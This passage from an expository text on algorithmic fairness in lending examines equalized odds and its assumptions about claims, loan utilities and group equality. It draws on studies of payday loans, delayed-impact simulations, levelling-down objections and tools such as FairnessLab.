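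| Value of a default | Average applicant, A | Average applicant, B | Average would-be defaulter, A | Average would-be defaulter, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 in both groups | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| −4 in both groups | 0.48 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| −1 in A, −2 in B | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

A defender of equalized odds can accept the first two rows, because people with the same repayment outcome fare equally well in both groups. The third row is a problem for the test. The lender approves 20% of defaulters in each group, but B's defaulters expect to lose twice as much as A's, even though equalized odds assumes that they have equal claims. To equalize the expected loss, the lender would have to approve only 10% of B's defaulters, which would violate equalized odds.

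### Why the value might differ

The obvious reason a loan's worth might differ between groups is that some have less money. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, suggest that a loan may do more for those groups. Baumann and colleagues allow the utility weights to differ by group, and cite Amartya Sen's argument that people differ in the real options they can get from the same resources.

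Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, model lending on the assumption that extra income matters less the more a person already has. Economists often represent this with the logarithm of income. Suppose a car loan lets two households, one with an income of $20,000 and one with $80,000, each earn $2,000 more. The poorer household gains ln(22/20) = 0.095 and the richer one ln(82/80) = 0.025, so the same loan is worth nearly four times as much to the poorer household. Losing $2,000 also hurts it about four times as much.

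Hu and Chen then ask how much weight a government would have to give each person's welfare for the lender's decisions to be the best ones for society. A lender that goes by scores treats two applicants with the same score alike. In this example, the government would have to give the richer household's welfare nearly four times the weight of the poorer one's, which few people would openly defend.

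It is less clear what a lender should do about the difference. Suppose a loan makes a difference of 10 to a repayer in group A and 15 to one in group B, and that A's repayers get loans 80% of the time and so expect 8. There are two ways to reach the figure of 15:

- A refusal leaves B's repayers at 0 and a loan takes them to 15. They expect 8 at an approval rate of 53%.
- A refusal leaves them at −5 and a loan takes them to 10, as in the earlier payday lender example, where they needed an approval rate of 87%.

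Group B benefits equally from a loan in both cases, but equal utility requires many fewer loans in the first case and more in the second. The first result is hard to accept because it means fewer loans for the people who gain most from them. It follows from counting only what the lender's decision adds and ignoring how badly off people were beforehand. Anyone correcting equalized odds for unequal utility has to decide whether to equalize people's gains or their final positions.

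### What loans do to borrowers

The best evidence on whether marginal loans help comes from comparing people who nearly got a loan with people who just got one. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports an experiment with a South African lender that charged about 200% a year on small, short-term loans. Loan officers reconsidered a random selection of applicants whom the lender had narrowly rejected. Six to twelve months later, these applicants were about 11 percentage points more likely to have a job than the others. They also had higher incomes and reported less hunger, though more stress. The loans appear to have been profitable, which suggests that the lender's cutoff had been too strict.

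Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt (2019) found much less favorable effects in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, which compares applicants just above and just below the credit score cutoffs of British payday lenders. These applicants are nearly identical, except that those above the cutoff get the loan. The loans briefly eased borrowers' finances and led them to take on more credit, but in the following months borrowers defaulted and exceeded their overdraft limits more often.

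Both studies concern expensive loans to people whom lenders nearly refused, and they disagree about whether such loans help. One reason may be that they measured different outcomes. A loan that keeps a commuter's car running could save her job but leave her with debts she can't manage, so she would count as a success in one study and a failure in the other. The countries also differ, as do the alternatives available to refused applicants.

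Neither result supplies the numbers that equalized odds needs. A study of people near a cutoff measures the average effect on future repayers and future defaulters together. If 60% of them repay, an average benefit of 4 could come from a gain of 10 for repayers and a loss of 5 for defaulters, or from a gain of 8 and a loss of 2. The third assumption requires a separate estimate of each effect in each group. Research comparing groups under fairness tests has mostly assumed values for these effects and simulated the consequences.

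### When default lowers a borrower's score

The best-known simulation of this kind is by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises when she repays and falls when she defaults, and refused applicants keep the scores they had. A group is better off if its average score rises. The authors set the rise at 75 points and the fall at 150, so a loan raises a person's expected score only if

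$$75p - 150(1-p) > 0,$$

which means that the chance of repayment $p$ must be above two thirds.

The lender has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it needs at least an 80% chance of repayment. Applicants with a 67% to 80% chance would, on average, benefit from a loan but lose the lender money. A fairness test that leads the lender to approve these applicants helps their group, but one that leads it to approve applicants with much lower chances harms the group.

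A group of 100 applicants might include 20 with a 90% chance of repaying, 20 with a 75% chance and 60 with a 50% chance. The lender approves the safest first.

| Loans | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 20 (the lender's most profitable choice) | +10.5 |
| 40 | +14.3 |
| 50 | +10.5 |
| 78 | 0 |
| 100 | −8.3 |

Up to 50 loans, the group does at least as well as it would with no fairness test. Between 50 and 78, its average score still rises, but by less than if the lender had pursued profit alone. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm. Beyond 78 the average score falls, which they call active harm. If the lender had to match a true positive rate of 80% in another group, it would make about 75 loans here, and the gain in average score would shrink to about 1 point.

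A lender bound by a fairness test can raise the worse-off group's rate to match the other group's, lower the other group's rate, or meet in the middle. Liu and colleagues show that it raises the worse-off group's rate most when that group is small, because bad loans to a few people cost less than turning away many profitable customers. So the harm is most likely for small minorities with low scores, who are often the people the test was meant to help.

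The tests differ in how easily they cause active harm, meaning a fall in a group's average credit score. Liu and colleagues compared black and white borrowers using 2003 credit scores prepared by Hardt and colleagues. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, statistical parity lowered the average score of black borrowers, while equality of opportunity left it about where lending purely for profit did. When a default cost ten times as much, neither test did active harm, because the lender was more cautious overall. Other distributions of scores reverse the ranking, and Liu and colleagues conclude that neither test gives better results in every case.

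Equality of opportunity can also hurt a group by giving it too few loans. Suppose 30 of group B's 100 applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and 70 have a 5% chance, while group A has 50 applicants with a 95% chance and 50 with a 60% chance. A lender with an 80% cutoff approves 30 people in B and 50 in A. It approves 89% of B's repayers but only 61% of A's, because few of B's repayers fall below the cutoff. To equalize the two rates, the lender may refuse some of B's safest applicants.

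Liu and colleagues did not study equalized odds, but their model gives a simple formula for it. If a group has base rate $b$, and the lender has true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, the group's average score changes by

$$75\,b\,t - 150\,(1-b)\,f.$$

In the two-group example, with $t$ at 80% and $f$ at 20%, group A's average rises by 42 points and group B's by 15. The lender satisfies equalized odds, but the gap between the groups grows by 27 points. If the lender instead approved half of the would-be defaulters in both groups, it would still satisfy equalized odds, but A's average would rise by 33 and B's would fall by 7.5. With these score changes, a group's average falls whenever $t/f$ is below $2(1-b)/b$, which is 2 for group B and 0.5 for group A, so a lender has to be more accurate to avoid harming a group with a lower base rate.

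A credit score is a poor measure of how someone's life is going. A borrower who defaults after paying for an urgent operation may not regret the loan, even though their score falls. Liu and colleagues point out that much of their analysis works with any other measure of well-being. They also found that fairness tests are more likely to help when a lender underestimates how well a group would repay, as it did with the immigrants in the earlier example. The lender then lends that group too little to begin with, and a test can force it to lend more.

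### Do the results hold for equalized odds?

Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Fair*, tested five fairness constraints, including equalized odds. They turned the same credit scores into records of individual applicants, trained four standard kinds of model, and used Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit to impose each constraint during training. They then gave each combination of prediction and outcome a value for the applicant, assuming that a loan doesn't benefit an applicant who defaults. Most of the constrained models left the disadvantaged group worse off than unconstrained models did. In synthetic data, the size of the group and the share of it that repaid made little difference.

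The experiment shows that the harm can occur at thresholds other than those of Liu and colleagues. It does not show how bad default is, because the researchers chose the value assigned to it. Someone who thinks a failed loan can still be worth having would get different totals from the same approvals.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines what happens next, when applicants return to the same lender with their new scores. A borrower who repaid is now a better risk, so a loan that looked slightly unprofitable can pay off later. In simulations with the same credit data, the most profitable cutoff for black applicants at the outset was about 655. When a repayment raised scores by 75 points, a default lowered them by 150 and a refusal lowered them by 50, for every cutoff between 655 and about 580 some lower cutoff did at least as well on both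 the lender's later losses and the worse-off group's rejection rate, and better on one of them. When a repayment raised scores by 150 points instead, the range extended down to about 550.

This result supports fairness tests that lead a lender to approve more of the worse-off group. The result is weaker when the test also makes the lender refuse more of the better-off group, since those refusals cost it money. When the goal was equal rejection rates, the lender's later losses were lowest with no weight on fairness.

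Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a measure can improve because people are doing worse. In their simulation, scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the lender approved more risky black applicants, more of them defaulted and became bad risks. The lender then correctly rejected them, and its accuracy went up. Something similar can happen with a test that counts refused applicants who would have repaid. If a refusal damages a person's finances so badly that she could no longer repay a loan, the next audit won't count refusing her as an error. An audit based on equalized odds would miss this harm, because it takes each applicant's repayment outcome as given.

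### Guessing the wrong utilities

A regulator might instead specify what loans are worth and require equal utility across groups. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) shows how this can backfire. Borrowers' real utilities are private, so the regulator has to assume values, and these will always be somewhat wrong.

Suppose a loan is worth 10 to members of group A and 20 to members of group B, and a refusal is worth 0. A profit-seeking bank approves 50% of A and 30% of B, so the average benefit is 5 in A and 6 in B, and A is worse off. A regulator that assumes every loan is worth the same concludes that B is disadvantaged and requires equal approval rates. The bank settles on 40% for both. This lowers A's average to 4 and raises B's to 8, so the rule hurts the group the regulator would have wanted to protect.

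The same analysis also shows that the rule helps the disadvantaged group whenever that group is disadvantaged under both the assumed and the real utilities, even if the size of the disadvantage differs. In the example, if the real value of B's loans were below about 16.7, B would be the worse-off group from the start, and the rule would help it. Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that no one can expect to lose by getting a loan, which is a large simplification for payday loans, though they say the assumption can be relaxed.

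### The defence that equal chances are a fair proxy

Lenders and regulators can reply that equalized odds leaves out what a loan means to a particular person because nobody can measure it, and a lender that tried would have to pry into applicants' lives. They can add that equal chances for people with the same outcome are public, checkable and hard to manipulate.

Ignoring differences in what a loan is worth to each group amounts to estimating that they are zero. That estimate is reasonable when nothing is known about how loans affect the two groups, but it is a bad one when the lender itself has set different terms. A lender that charges group B a higher rate knows, without surveying borrowers, that its loans are worth less to B's repayers.

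Lenders also know the size of each loan. Ben-Porat and colleagues describe a version of equality of opportunity that weights repayers by how much money they need. Suppose 40 of B's 50 repayers want $2,000 and the other 10 want $20,000, and the lender approves all the small loans and none of the large ones. Its true positive rate in B is 80%, the same as in A, but it has lent B's repayers 29% of the money they asked for. If it approves A's loans without regard to size, A's repayers get about 80% of the money they asked for.

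Other effects can be observed later. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes a method for training a model when nobody has a formula for how its decisions affect people. The method needs only records of what happened to people after an earlier model's decisions, such as their savings rates or any other measurable effect. Banks hold a lot of this data. The bank accounts that Ganong and Noel used to study mortgage default would also show whether a loan was followed by rising income or by overdrafts. Like the estimates of repayment discussed earlier, though, these records provide little information about the kinds of applicants the earlier model always refused.

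The most direct approach is to model applicants' utilities alongside the lender's profit. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) does this for several datasets, including a well-known set of German credit records. The study first identified the policies that best balanced accuracy and equality of opportunity, then calculated the lender's profit and applicants' utility under those policies. Many turned out to be poor compromises between profit and utility. Searching directly for good combinations of the two gave a much wider choice, but making the groups' utilities fully equal cut the lender's utility to below 75% of its maximum.

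In one run, Gupta and colleagues assumed that women gain more than men from a loan they repay. Policies with separate rules for men and women still offered better compromises than a single rule, and adding some randomness to decisions improved the compromises further. But the researchers picked the size of the extra benefit to women, and they say that their values are not meant as recommendations. The exercise shows that a lender can take unequal utilities into account once it has them. The simulation was not designed to test whether women in Germany do gain more from a repaid loan.

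The strongest argument for keeping equal approval rates is that a lender free to set its own utilities could decide that default is especially harmful to group B and refuse more of its members for their own protection. A lender following equal utility would do this in the third row of the first table. It would save money, since it loses on those loans anyway, and it could describe the saving as fairness. Equal approval rates prevent this, so they are a sensible starting point. But anyone who can show that a lender's prices, loan sizes or collection practices differ by group has good grounds for rejecting a passing result.

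## The assumption that equality between groups is what claims require

A critic can reject equalized odds because it demands equality between groups, even while accepting that people with the same repayment outcome have equal claims, that repayers may fare better than defaulters, and that a loan is worth the same in every group. One objection is that a lender can make two groups equal by denying more loans to the better-treated one, which satisfies nobody's claim. Another is that claims belong to individuals, and equal group averages don't ensure that any particular person's claim is satisfied.

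### Levelling down

The lottery that cut approvals of group A's repayers from 90% to B's 80% shows the first problem.

| | Model alone | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to A's would-be repayers | 72 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Loans to A's would-be defaulters | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Loans to B's would-be repayers | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Loans to B's would-be defaulters | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
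| Lender's profit | $1,032 | $724 |

In the right-hand column, eight more people in A who would have repaid go without a loan, nothing changes for anyone in B, and the lender earns $308 less. The only people who might gain are the two additional people in A who get loans and default, and they gain only if a loan is worth having even when the borrower defaults. This case raises what philosophers call the levelling-down objection. If equality is valuable in itself, the right-hand column must be better than the left in some respect, but it is hard to identify anyone for whom it is better.

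This result follows from the method. Weerts and colleagues point out that choosing cutoffs and drawing lots cannot make a model predict better for the group it predicts badly. When one group's predictions are worse at every cutoff, the method can equalize the groups only by making the other group's predictions worse. This can still help the first group if places are scarce. An employer with twenty interview slots who turns away a candidate from one group can interview a candidate from the other. A lender with no fixed number of loans does not free up a loan by refusing someone, so the eight refusals in A do not help B.

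### Rules that tolerate some inequality

Baumann and colleagues give formulas for maximin, sufficiency and a third pattern of justice, priority. Let $u_A(r)$ and $u_B(r)$ be the expected utility of would-be repayers in groups A and B when the lender follows policy $r$. The same formulas apply to defaulters.

Maximin chooses the policy that does best by whichever group is worse off:

$$\max_r \; \min\{u_A(r),\, u_B(r)\}.$$

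Priority adds the two averages but gives extra weight to the worse-off group:

$$\max_r \; \bigl[k\,u_{\text{worse}}(r) + u_{\text{better}}(r)\bigr], \quad k>1.$$

Sufficiency only requires that every group reach a minimum $t$:

$$u_A(r) \ge t \quad\text{and}\quad u_B(r) \ge t.$$

Suppose the lender has a third option besides the model alone and the lottery. It can move some of its underwriters from A's files to B's, and would then approve 85% of A's repayers and 82% of B's. A loan is again worth 10 to a repayer.

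| Policy | Average benefit, A's repayers | Average benefit, B's repayers | Repayers who get loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 9.0 | 8.0 | 112 |
| Lottery in A | 8.0 | 8.0 | 104 |
| Underwriters moved to B | 8.5 | 8.2 | 109 |

Of these rules, only strict equality selects the lottery. Maximin favors moving the underwriters, because 8.2 is the highest figure the worse-off group can reach. Under priority, the choice depends on $k$. At $k=2$ the three policies score 25, 24 and 24.9, so the lender keeps its model, but above $k=2.5$ it moves the underwriters. As $k$ grows without limit, priority turns into maximin. All three policies meet a minimum of 8, but only moving the underwriters meets a minimum of 8.1.

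Moving the underwriters means that four repayers in A lose their loans and one in B gets one. The move is better by maximin, which is applied here to group averages regardless of how many people each one covers. Someone drawn to maximin out of concern for the worst-off *people* might well object, since a repayer who is refused a loan is as badly off in A as in B.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, retell the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's well-known argument for sufficiency. Ten people each need five units of food to survive, and there are forty units. If each gets an equal share of four, everyone dies, whereas unequal shares can save eight. This is a strong argument against equal shares but not against equal chances, because the ten could draw lots for eight full portions, giving each an 80% chance of living. Equalized odds concerns approval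 rates, which are closer to chances than to shares, so Frankfurt's argument is weaker against it than one might expect.

Baumann and colleagues also suggest a hybrid rule that makes the groups equal, provided that no group ends up worse off than it would be with no fairness rule. In the example, this forbids the lottery and requires the lender to raise the approval rate for B's repayers to 90%, which it may have no way to do. Better data would help, but as Baumann and colleagues note, inequalities in society show up in good data too, so equality may not be reachable without a loss to someone.

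### When tightening a constraint hurts both groups

In the lottery example only one group loses. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, proved that enforcing a fairness constraint can leave both groups worse off. They studied support vector machines, which draw a boundary through the data and approve everyone on one side of it. The model must keep a measure of disparity between two groups below a tolerance $\epsilon$, so a smaller $\epsilon$ is a stricter fairness rule. A group's welfare is the share of its members who are approved.

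Whenever the constraint changes the model, tightening it makes the lender worse off. Hu and Chen showed that from any starting point with $\epsilon$ above zero, some further tightening benefits neither group, and that from certain starting points, some tightening leaves both groups strictly worse off. In those cases the lender, group A and group B would all prefer the model that scores worse on fairness. A regulator who always prefers the "fairer" of two models therefore violates the Pareto principle, the axiom of welfare economics that society should prefer an arrangement everybody prefers.

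These results show what can happen, but not how often it does. They also use a substitute for the usual fairness tests, which are hard to optimize directly. The substitute limits the covariance between a person's group and their distance from the boundary. Whether a person gets a loan depends only on which side of the boundary they fall, so a rule about distances can move people across it in ways that have little to do with helping either group. Hu and Chen say their analysis extends to other models that minimize a convex loss under such constraints.

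Their measure of welfare matters more for lending because it counts every approval as a benefit. If failed loans do harm, some cases that look like losses for everyone would be gains.

### What defenders of equality say

Some egalitarians accept that levelling down makes things fairer. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi cite the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin, who defend equality as the best description of justice, before any compromise with other values, even when that requires levelling down. On this view, the lottery makes the lender's policy fairer but worse in other respects, and a sensible lender might decline to run it.

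Broome's theory has the same structure. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one kidney. A lottery that gives each a 50% chance treats them equally, and so does one that gives each a 49% chance and leaves a 2% chance that the hospital destroys the kidney. Castro's *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) explains that Broome finds the two lotteries equally fair but prefers the first because it is good for claims to be satisfied. Someone who accepts Broome's theory can therefore call A's lottery fair and still refuse to run it.

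This makes the fourth assumption defensible, but it weakens the conclusion we can draw from a failed test. If fairness is one value among several, failing equalized odds isn't enough reason for a lender to close the gap by any means available.

A reply based on Rawls is more awkward for critics, since many of them take maximin from him. Rawls allowed inequalities that benefit the least advantaged, but he gave fair equality of opportunity priority over that rule. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi read this as a two-stage procedure that first discards every arrangement that gives some groups unfair opportunities, then picks the best of the rest for the worst-off. Critics who want to replace equality between groups with maximin need a reason to skip the first stage.

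Defenders can also say that the objection is to the lottery, not the test. B's repayers may have a real complaint about the gap between 80% and 90%, and the proper remedy would be a better model for B. The lottery costs the lender $308, which then gives it an incentive to improve the model, as Hardt and colleagues intended. Weerts and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law here, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A lender that runs the lottery passes every later audit while its model still predicts badly for B, and the auditor loses the evidence of the problem. This seems the best of the replies, but it doesn't help when nobody can improve the predictions for B.

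### Holm's argument from equal chances

Even if equality is the right pattern, an individual's claim may not be the sort of thing that an equal group rate can satisfy. Holm (2023), in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness*, tried to connect the two by way of Broome's lottery. He argued that equalized odds, predictive parity and related tests all apply one idea of fairness, the satisfaction of claims in proportion to their strength, and disagree only about what gives a person a claim. Castro and Loi (2023), in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, set out the argument like this:

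1. When an agent can't satisfy everyone's claim in proportion to its strength, it is fair if people with equal claims get equal chances of the good.
2. A group test, applied to the right people and the right good, ensures that those people have equal chances.
3. So an agent who meets the right group test is fair.

In the lender's case, the people with a claim are those who would repay, and the good is a loan. Both groups have a true positive rate of 80%, so everyone who would repay supposedly has an 80% chance of getting one.

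Castro and Loi reject the second premise. A group's true positive rate is the share of its repayers who are approved, which need not be any one repayer's chance of approval. Most scoring models are deterministic, so the decision is fixed once an applicant's details are in the file. Of A's 80 repayers, 64 were certain to get a loan and 16 were certain not to, so none of them had an 80% chance even though the group's rate was 80%.

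Even a lender that draws lots can give equal rates to men and women, and to black and white applicants, while treating one combination of sex and race much worse.

| Loans to would-be repayers | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 312 of 400 (78%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Black | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The rate is 80% for men, women, white applicants and black applicants, but 40% for black women. An auditor who compares rates by race and then by sex does not find this gap.

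### The same 50% chance at very different risks

The mismatch between group rates and individual chances is especially clear in Hardt and colleagues' method, which sets two cutoffs and uses a lottery for scores between them. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to the same TransUnion credit scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, and examines the effects on individuals instead of groups.

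White applicants who scored 49.5 and 25 had the same 50% chance of a loan, although the one who scored 25 was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant who scored 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one who scored 25. Black applicants in their group's middle band had a 97.2% chance. Neither the 50% chance nor the 97.2% chance was available to both groups.

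Small and colleagues propose a further test called equalised individual odds. If people in one group can reach a given chance of approval at some score, people in every other group must be able to reach the same chance at some score too. They admit that this is a fairly weak requirement. The scores don't have to match, and people at those scores don't have to be equally likely to repay.

They also replaced the flat lottery with a curve that rises smoothly from the lower cutoff to the upper one. This made the applicant at 49.5 between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one at 25, depending on the curve. Accuracy changed by less than 0.02 percentage points, and the groups' error rates stayed practically equal. The lender can thus satisfy equalized odds with either the flat lottery or the curve, even though an applicant's chances can differ greatly between them.

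Whether the curve is fairer depends on who has a claim. Small and colleagues treat the flat 50% as a fault because it disregards risk. If claims depend on risk, they are right. But equalized odds assumes that claims depend on whether a person would repay, so a person at 49.5 and a person at 25 who would both repay have equal claims. Broome's lottery would give them equal chances, while the smooth curve makes their chances unequal. The person with the clearest complaint is a would-be repayer at 24.5, who has no chance under either the flat lottery or a curve that starts from the same lower cutoff.

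Unless a lender can predict repayment perfectly, it can't give every would-be repayer the same chance of a loan and still favor repayers over defaulters. Let $q(s)$ be the chance of approval for someone with score $s$. If all would-be repayers are to have the same chance, $q(s)$ must be the same at every score where anybody repays, which is nearly every score. Defaulters have those scores too, so they get loans at the same rate. The lender's true and false positive rates are then equal, and it might as well ignore the scores and approve people at random. No lender would accept that, and a lender that uses its scores can equalize repayers' chances between groups only on average.

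### Two ways to repair the argument

Castro and Loi suggest that fair chances and group rates may still be related, because the tests might equalize the chances of "statistical individuals", such as a man who will repay and a woman who will repay, who are individuals in the way the average American is. Castro and Loi developed the idea in *The Representative Individuals Approach to Fair Machine Learning*, which treats the group rate as the probability that a hypothetical person who represents a social role will receive a good. Rawls had earlier used a similar idea when he stated his principle for the worst-off in terms of the expectations of a representative member of a social class.

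The proposal makes sense of the probabilities, but a real applicant may wonder why a hypothetical applicant's prospects should console her. The result also depends entirely on which roles are listed. In the table above, the representative woman and the representative black applicant each have an 80% chance, but the representative black woman has a 40% chance.

Castro's later paper drops group rates from the definition of fairness. Suppose a hospital holds a lottery for a kidney and the physical world is deterministic, so that the winner was bound to win. The lottery can still be fair, provided that the result doesn't depend on the wrong sort of fact, so that nobody who lost would have won by having friends at the hospital. Castro also imagines a law school that admits applicants whose predicted first-year grade is above 3.7. A white man of average ability and diligence has a predicted grade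 of 3.8 and gets in. If he had been a black woman of the same ability and diligence, unequal treatment at earlier stages would have lowered the college grades and test score, the prediction would have been 3.5, and the school would have rejected the application. The school treats two people with equal claims differently because of race and sex.

On this account, a gap in error rates is only evidence of unfairness. That agrees with how Hardt and colleagues presented equalized odds. It also fits Hedden's coin example, where moving a person and her coin to the other room would not change the prediction, so the predictor is fair even though its error rates differ. But nobody can observe what would have happened to an applicant had she been of another race. An auditor therefore needs a causal model of how race affects income, savings and credit history, and people who disagree about the model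 will disagree about whether a predictor is fair.

### Group tests as a measure of where mistakes fall

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi offer a reading where group rates matter in themselves, not as estimates of any individual's chances. Theories of distributive justice, they say, describe how benefits should be spread among individuals. Real decision systems never match that ideal, so an assessment needs to check separately how far the results are from it and whether the departures fall more heavily on some groups. Fairness tests such as equalized odds check only the second.

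They give an example for each half of the distinction. In the first, a teacher whose students all deserve a B gives a C to everyone in one small group and a B to everyone else. Few marks are wrong, so the results are close to just overall, but all the wrong marks go to that group. In the second, a bank clerk decides each loan application by tossing a coin. The results are far from what anyone thinks borrowers deserve, yet no group does worse than another.

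Suppose the ideal is for the lender to approve everyone who would repay and refuse everyone who would default. The lender in the two-group example makes 20 mistakes in each group, counting both refused repayers and approved defaulters. Equalized odds requires that people who would repay are equally likely to be refused in both groups, and that people who would default are equally likely to be approved in both.

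Castro and Loi's objection no longer applies on this reading. An applicant who would repay has a claim to the loan itself, which the lender either satisfies or doesn't. The true positive rate is the share of these claims that the lender satisfies in each group, so using it doesn't require assuming that any individual had an 80% chance of getting a loan. The account also explains why the coin-tossing lender and the lender that favors defaulters can pass one check even though they fail the other.

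Someone who rejects equality as an ideal can still use an equality test to look for mistakes. Hertweck and colleagues compare two sets of hourly wages for six equally talented people, three in group A and three in a marginalized group B. In the first, A gets €10, €30 and €50 and B gets €20, €40 and €60. In the second, B gets €10, €20 and €30 and A gets €40, €50 and €60. The lowest wage is €10 in both, so maximin ranks them equally. But in the second, everyone in B earns less than everyone in A, which gives a supporter of maximin reason to prefer the first.

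But the quantity compared across groups has to change with the ideal. Under sufficiency, it should be the share of people who reach the minimum, because an average can mislead. Suppose a person needs 5 units of benefit to get by. In one group, 95 people have 6 and 5 people have −20, for an average of 4.7. In another, 95 people have 4 and 5 people have 50, for an average of 6.3. The second group passes a test of averages although nearly everyone in it falls short. This counts against the formulas that Baumann and colleagues gave for sufficiency and maximin, which apply the pattern to group averages. Hertweck and Heitz helped write both papers.

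Levelling down remains a problem under the new reading. The lender departs from the ideal 30 times with the model alone and 40 times with the lottery. The lottery spreads mistakes evenly by making ten more of them, so it does better on one check and worse on the other. Hertweck and colleagues accept that demanding equal mistakes carries this risk, and they treat the balance between the two checks as a moral question. They borrow their alternative from "leveling up", a proposal by the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and her colleagues Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. It requires every group to reach a minimum rate and accepts differences above it. If the minimum for would-be repayers were 75%, the lender could keep its model, with 90% in A and 80% in B. Anyone who thinks B's repayers are still owed an explanation for the remaining gap will want to keep the equality test.

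## Stating and contesting the assumptions

A lender that reports equal true and false positive rates has taken a position on who has a claim to a loan, what loans are worth and whether groups should be equal. Usually nobody at the lender has written that position down, so a refused applicant has no stated position to contest. The derivation by Baumann and colleagues can also be used in reverse, so that people first say what they believe about loans and claims and then derive the test from their answers.

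### Four questions about one loan

The questions are these:

1. What are a loan and a refusal worth to someone who would repay, and to someone who would default?
2. Which groups should the lender compare?
3. Which applicants have equal claims?
4. What is the right way to spread the benefit among people with equal claims?

The first answer sets the four utility weights. The second and third determine whose utility the lender averages, and the fourth determines what the averages should look like.

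The two-group lender described earlier approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. Ruth works in its credit department, and Idris advises people in debt. They agree that a repaid loan is worth 10 to the borrower, a failed loan −4 and a refusal 0, but they disagree about the third question. Ruth thinks applicants with the same repayment outcome have equal claims. Idris thinks all applicants have equal claims, because most people default through misfortune.

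| | Ruth | Idris |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a repaid loan, failed loan and refusal | 10, −4, 0 | 10, −4, 0 |
| Groups | A and B | A and B |
| Equal claims | Applicants with the same repayment outcome | All applicants |
| Pattern of justice | Equality | Equality |
| Resulting test | Equalized odds | Equal average benefit per applicant |
| Averages | 8 for repayers and −0.8 for defaulters, in both groups | 6.24 in A, 3.6 in B |
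| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

Only 50 of group B's 100 applicants would repay, so even a lender with perfect foresight could give the group an average of no more than 5. B cannot reach A's 6.24, so the lender can make the groups equal only by treating A worse. Idris could not have seen this problem in the approval rates. He might accept worse treatment for A, or he might change his fourth answer to maximin and ask the lender to bring B's average as close to 5 as it can.

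Changing one answer can lead to a different test. Idris would adopt statistical parity if he decided that a loan is worth the same to everyone who gets one. Ruth would adopt equality of opportunity if she decided that would-be defaulters have no claim to a loan.

### A tool that asks the questions

In *FairnessLab*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) turned the procedure into free software. The user uploads a table of past decisions and answers the four questions above, plus two more. These cover what each outcome is worth to the decision-maker and how much of that value it should give up for fairness.

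The program scores decisions on the decision-maker's average benefit and on how far they depart from the user's own idea of fairness. It tries many pairs of cutoffs, one cutoff per group, plots each pair as a dot, and marks the dots that no other dot beats on both scores.

The lottery in the previous section shows why the sixth question is needed. Compared with using the model alone, it closed the gap between A's and B's repayers but cost the lender $308, so someone has to say whether closing the gap is worth the money.

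As a demonstration, Hertweck and colleagues audited COMPAS, which courts use to predict reoffending. They found decision rules that beat the existing decisions on both scores, and concluded that reducing the bias would require treating minority defendants more favorably than earlier audits had suggested. They also warn that separate cutoffs cannot make such a tool fair when the justice system around it is unfair, and that the answers depend on what the prediction is for. Using COMPAS to offer people places in a rehabilitation program would require different utilities from using it to jail them.

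The software accepts any answers. A payday lender could enter +10 for a failed loan and still receive a chart. Any protection against this comes from publication. Hertweck and colleagues propose a fairness report that lists every choice with its justification, so that outsiders can examine them and companies find it harder to hide behind an unsuitable test.

If Ruth's bank published her four answers under its own name, with reasons, people could dispute each one. A borrower in group B who pays 25% interest, while group A pays 8%, could dispute the first. An auditor who found that black women fare much worse than the separate figures for race and sex suggest could dispute the second. Idris could use the bank-account evidence on mortgage default to dispute the third, and a good borrower in group A who was denied a loan by the lottery could object to the fourth.

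It would also help if critics could do the calculations themselves. The code that Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues published for the underlying framework keeps the fairness criterion in a settings file, so a critic can change an answer and redraw the chart. But to do this for a real lender, the critic would need the lender's records, which may stay private even if the lender publishes its reasons.

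### Working out people's views from cases

Many people can't readily say who has an equal claim to a loan, but they may still have firm views about particular applicants. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework* (Yaghini, Krause and Heidari, 2021) presents a way to infer a person's general view from their judgments about pairs of people.

A participant sees two people and says which of them deserves the better decision. The method assumes that desert is a weighted sum of a person's characteristics, including the eventual outcome. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ list the characteristics of the two people, and $\delta$ lists the participant's weights, the chance that the participant picks the first person is

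$$\Phi\bigl(\delta\cdot(z_1-z_2)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A computer then searches for the weights that make the participant's actual answers most likely.

In a loan version, one applicant would repay but has little need for the money, and the other would default but needs it badly. Someone who gives repayment a weight of 0.8 and need a weight of 0.5 picks the repayer about 62% of the time, because the difference is 0.3. Someone who gives repayment the same weight and need none picks the repayer about 79% of the time. After enough pairs, these two people's choices are easy to tell apart.

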